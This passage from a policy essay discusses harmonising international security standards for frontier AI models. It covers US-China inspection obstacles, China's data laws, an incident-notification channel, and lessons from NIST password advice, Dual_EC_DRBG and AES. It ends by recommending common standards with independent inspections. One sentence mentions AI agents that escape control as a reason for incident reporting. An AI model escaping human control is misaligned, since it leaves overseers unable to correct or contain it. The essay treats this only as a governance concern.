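Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the US and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. An agreement without China would therefore leave out one of the two main producers. But American developers design their strongest defences partly against Chinese intelligence services, and would not let Chinese officials inspect those defences. China has the same reason to keep American inspectors out of its laboratories.

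Altman's comparison with the IAEA is partly helpful. The agency has inspected civilian nuclear sites in rival countries since the Cold War. Its inspectors can weigh and seal uranium without being able to copy it, but a visitor who gained access to model weights could copy them and leave the originals untouched.

China's laws add to the problem. Its standard for generative AI services barely covers weight security, and its Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer selling a model in Europe might need Beijing's permission to send its access logs to the AI Office. This matters less for models that Chinese companies publish openly, because their weights are no longer secret.

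It is more realistic for the US and China to warn each other about incidents, because neither side has to reveal its defences. Curi reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed notifying each other when an AI incident became a national security risk. The US announced an incident channel on 25 September. The two governments would still need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, and common severity levels could help. The channel would be more useful for agents that escape control than for espionage, because a government that had stolen a model would be very unlikely to report the theft.

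### Whether to harmonise early

Critics of early harmonisation can point to standards that stayed in use after the evidence had turned against them. For years NIST advised organisations to make staff change their passwords regularly. It dropped the advice in 2017 because people responded by choosing weaker, more predictable passwords. By then the advice was in other rulebooks, and the payment card industry's 2022 standard still required changes every 90 days for some accounts. Security for frontier models is changing faster than password policy, and dozens of governments would take longer than one to correct a mistake in a shared rule.

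A common standard can also spread a flaw to every country that adopts it. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, and an ISO standard also included it. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose the method's constants could have given themselves a way to predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done this, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. The case also gives other countries a reason to be wary of standards that one government leads.

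But open review can find such flaws, and the researchers could examine the method because NIST had published it. NIST chose AES, today's main encryption standard, through an open international competition. Two Belgian cryptographers won, and AES has remained secure through more than 20 years of worldwide use. Shared standards attract more scrutiny than private ones if outsiders can read them and their authors respond.

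The danger of a shared flaw also depends on whether countries share the rule, the inspection or both. Suppose three regulators each have an independent 70 per cent chance of finding a weakness in a developer's defences. All three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. If only one inspected and the other two accepted its finding, they would miss it 30 per cent of the time. Regulators could use the same rule and still inspect separately, so this is an argument more against full reciprocity than against harmonisation. But if the common rule did not require inspectors to check the area where the weakness lies, three inspections would be little better than one.

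Waiting also makes rules harder to align. The EU adopted NIS2, the AI Act and the CRA within two years of one another and is now trying to connect reporting duties and definitions that companies have already built systems around. Frontier AI security has few laws and few regulated companies so far, so changes are still easy to make.

Governments should therefore start by agreeing common standards for well-understood controls, the contents of access logs and a severity scale for incidents. Each standard needs a fixed review date and a quick way to withdraw a measure that attackers have defeated. Countries should remain free to set stricter requirements, as EU member states are under NIS2, and at least two regulators should independently inspect the most dangerous models.
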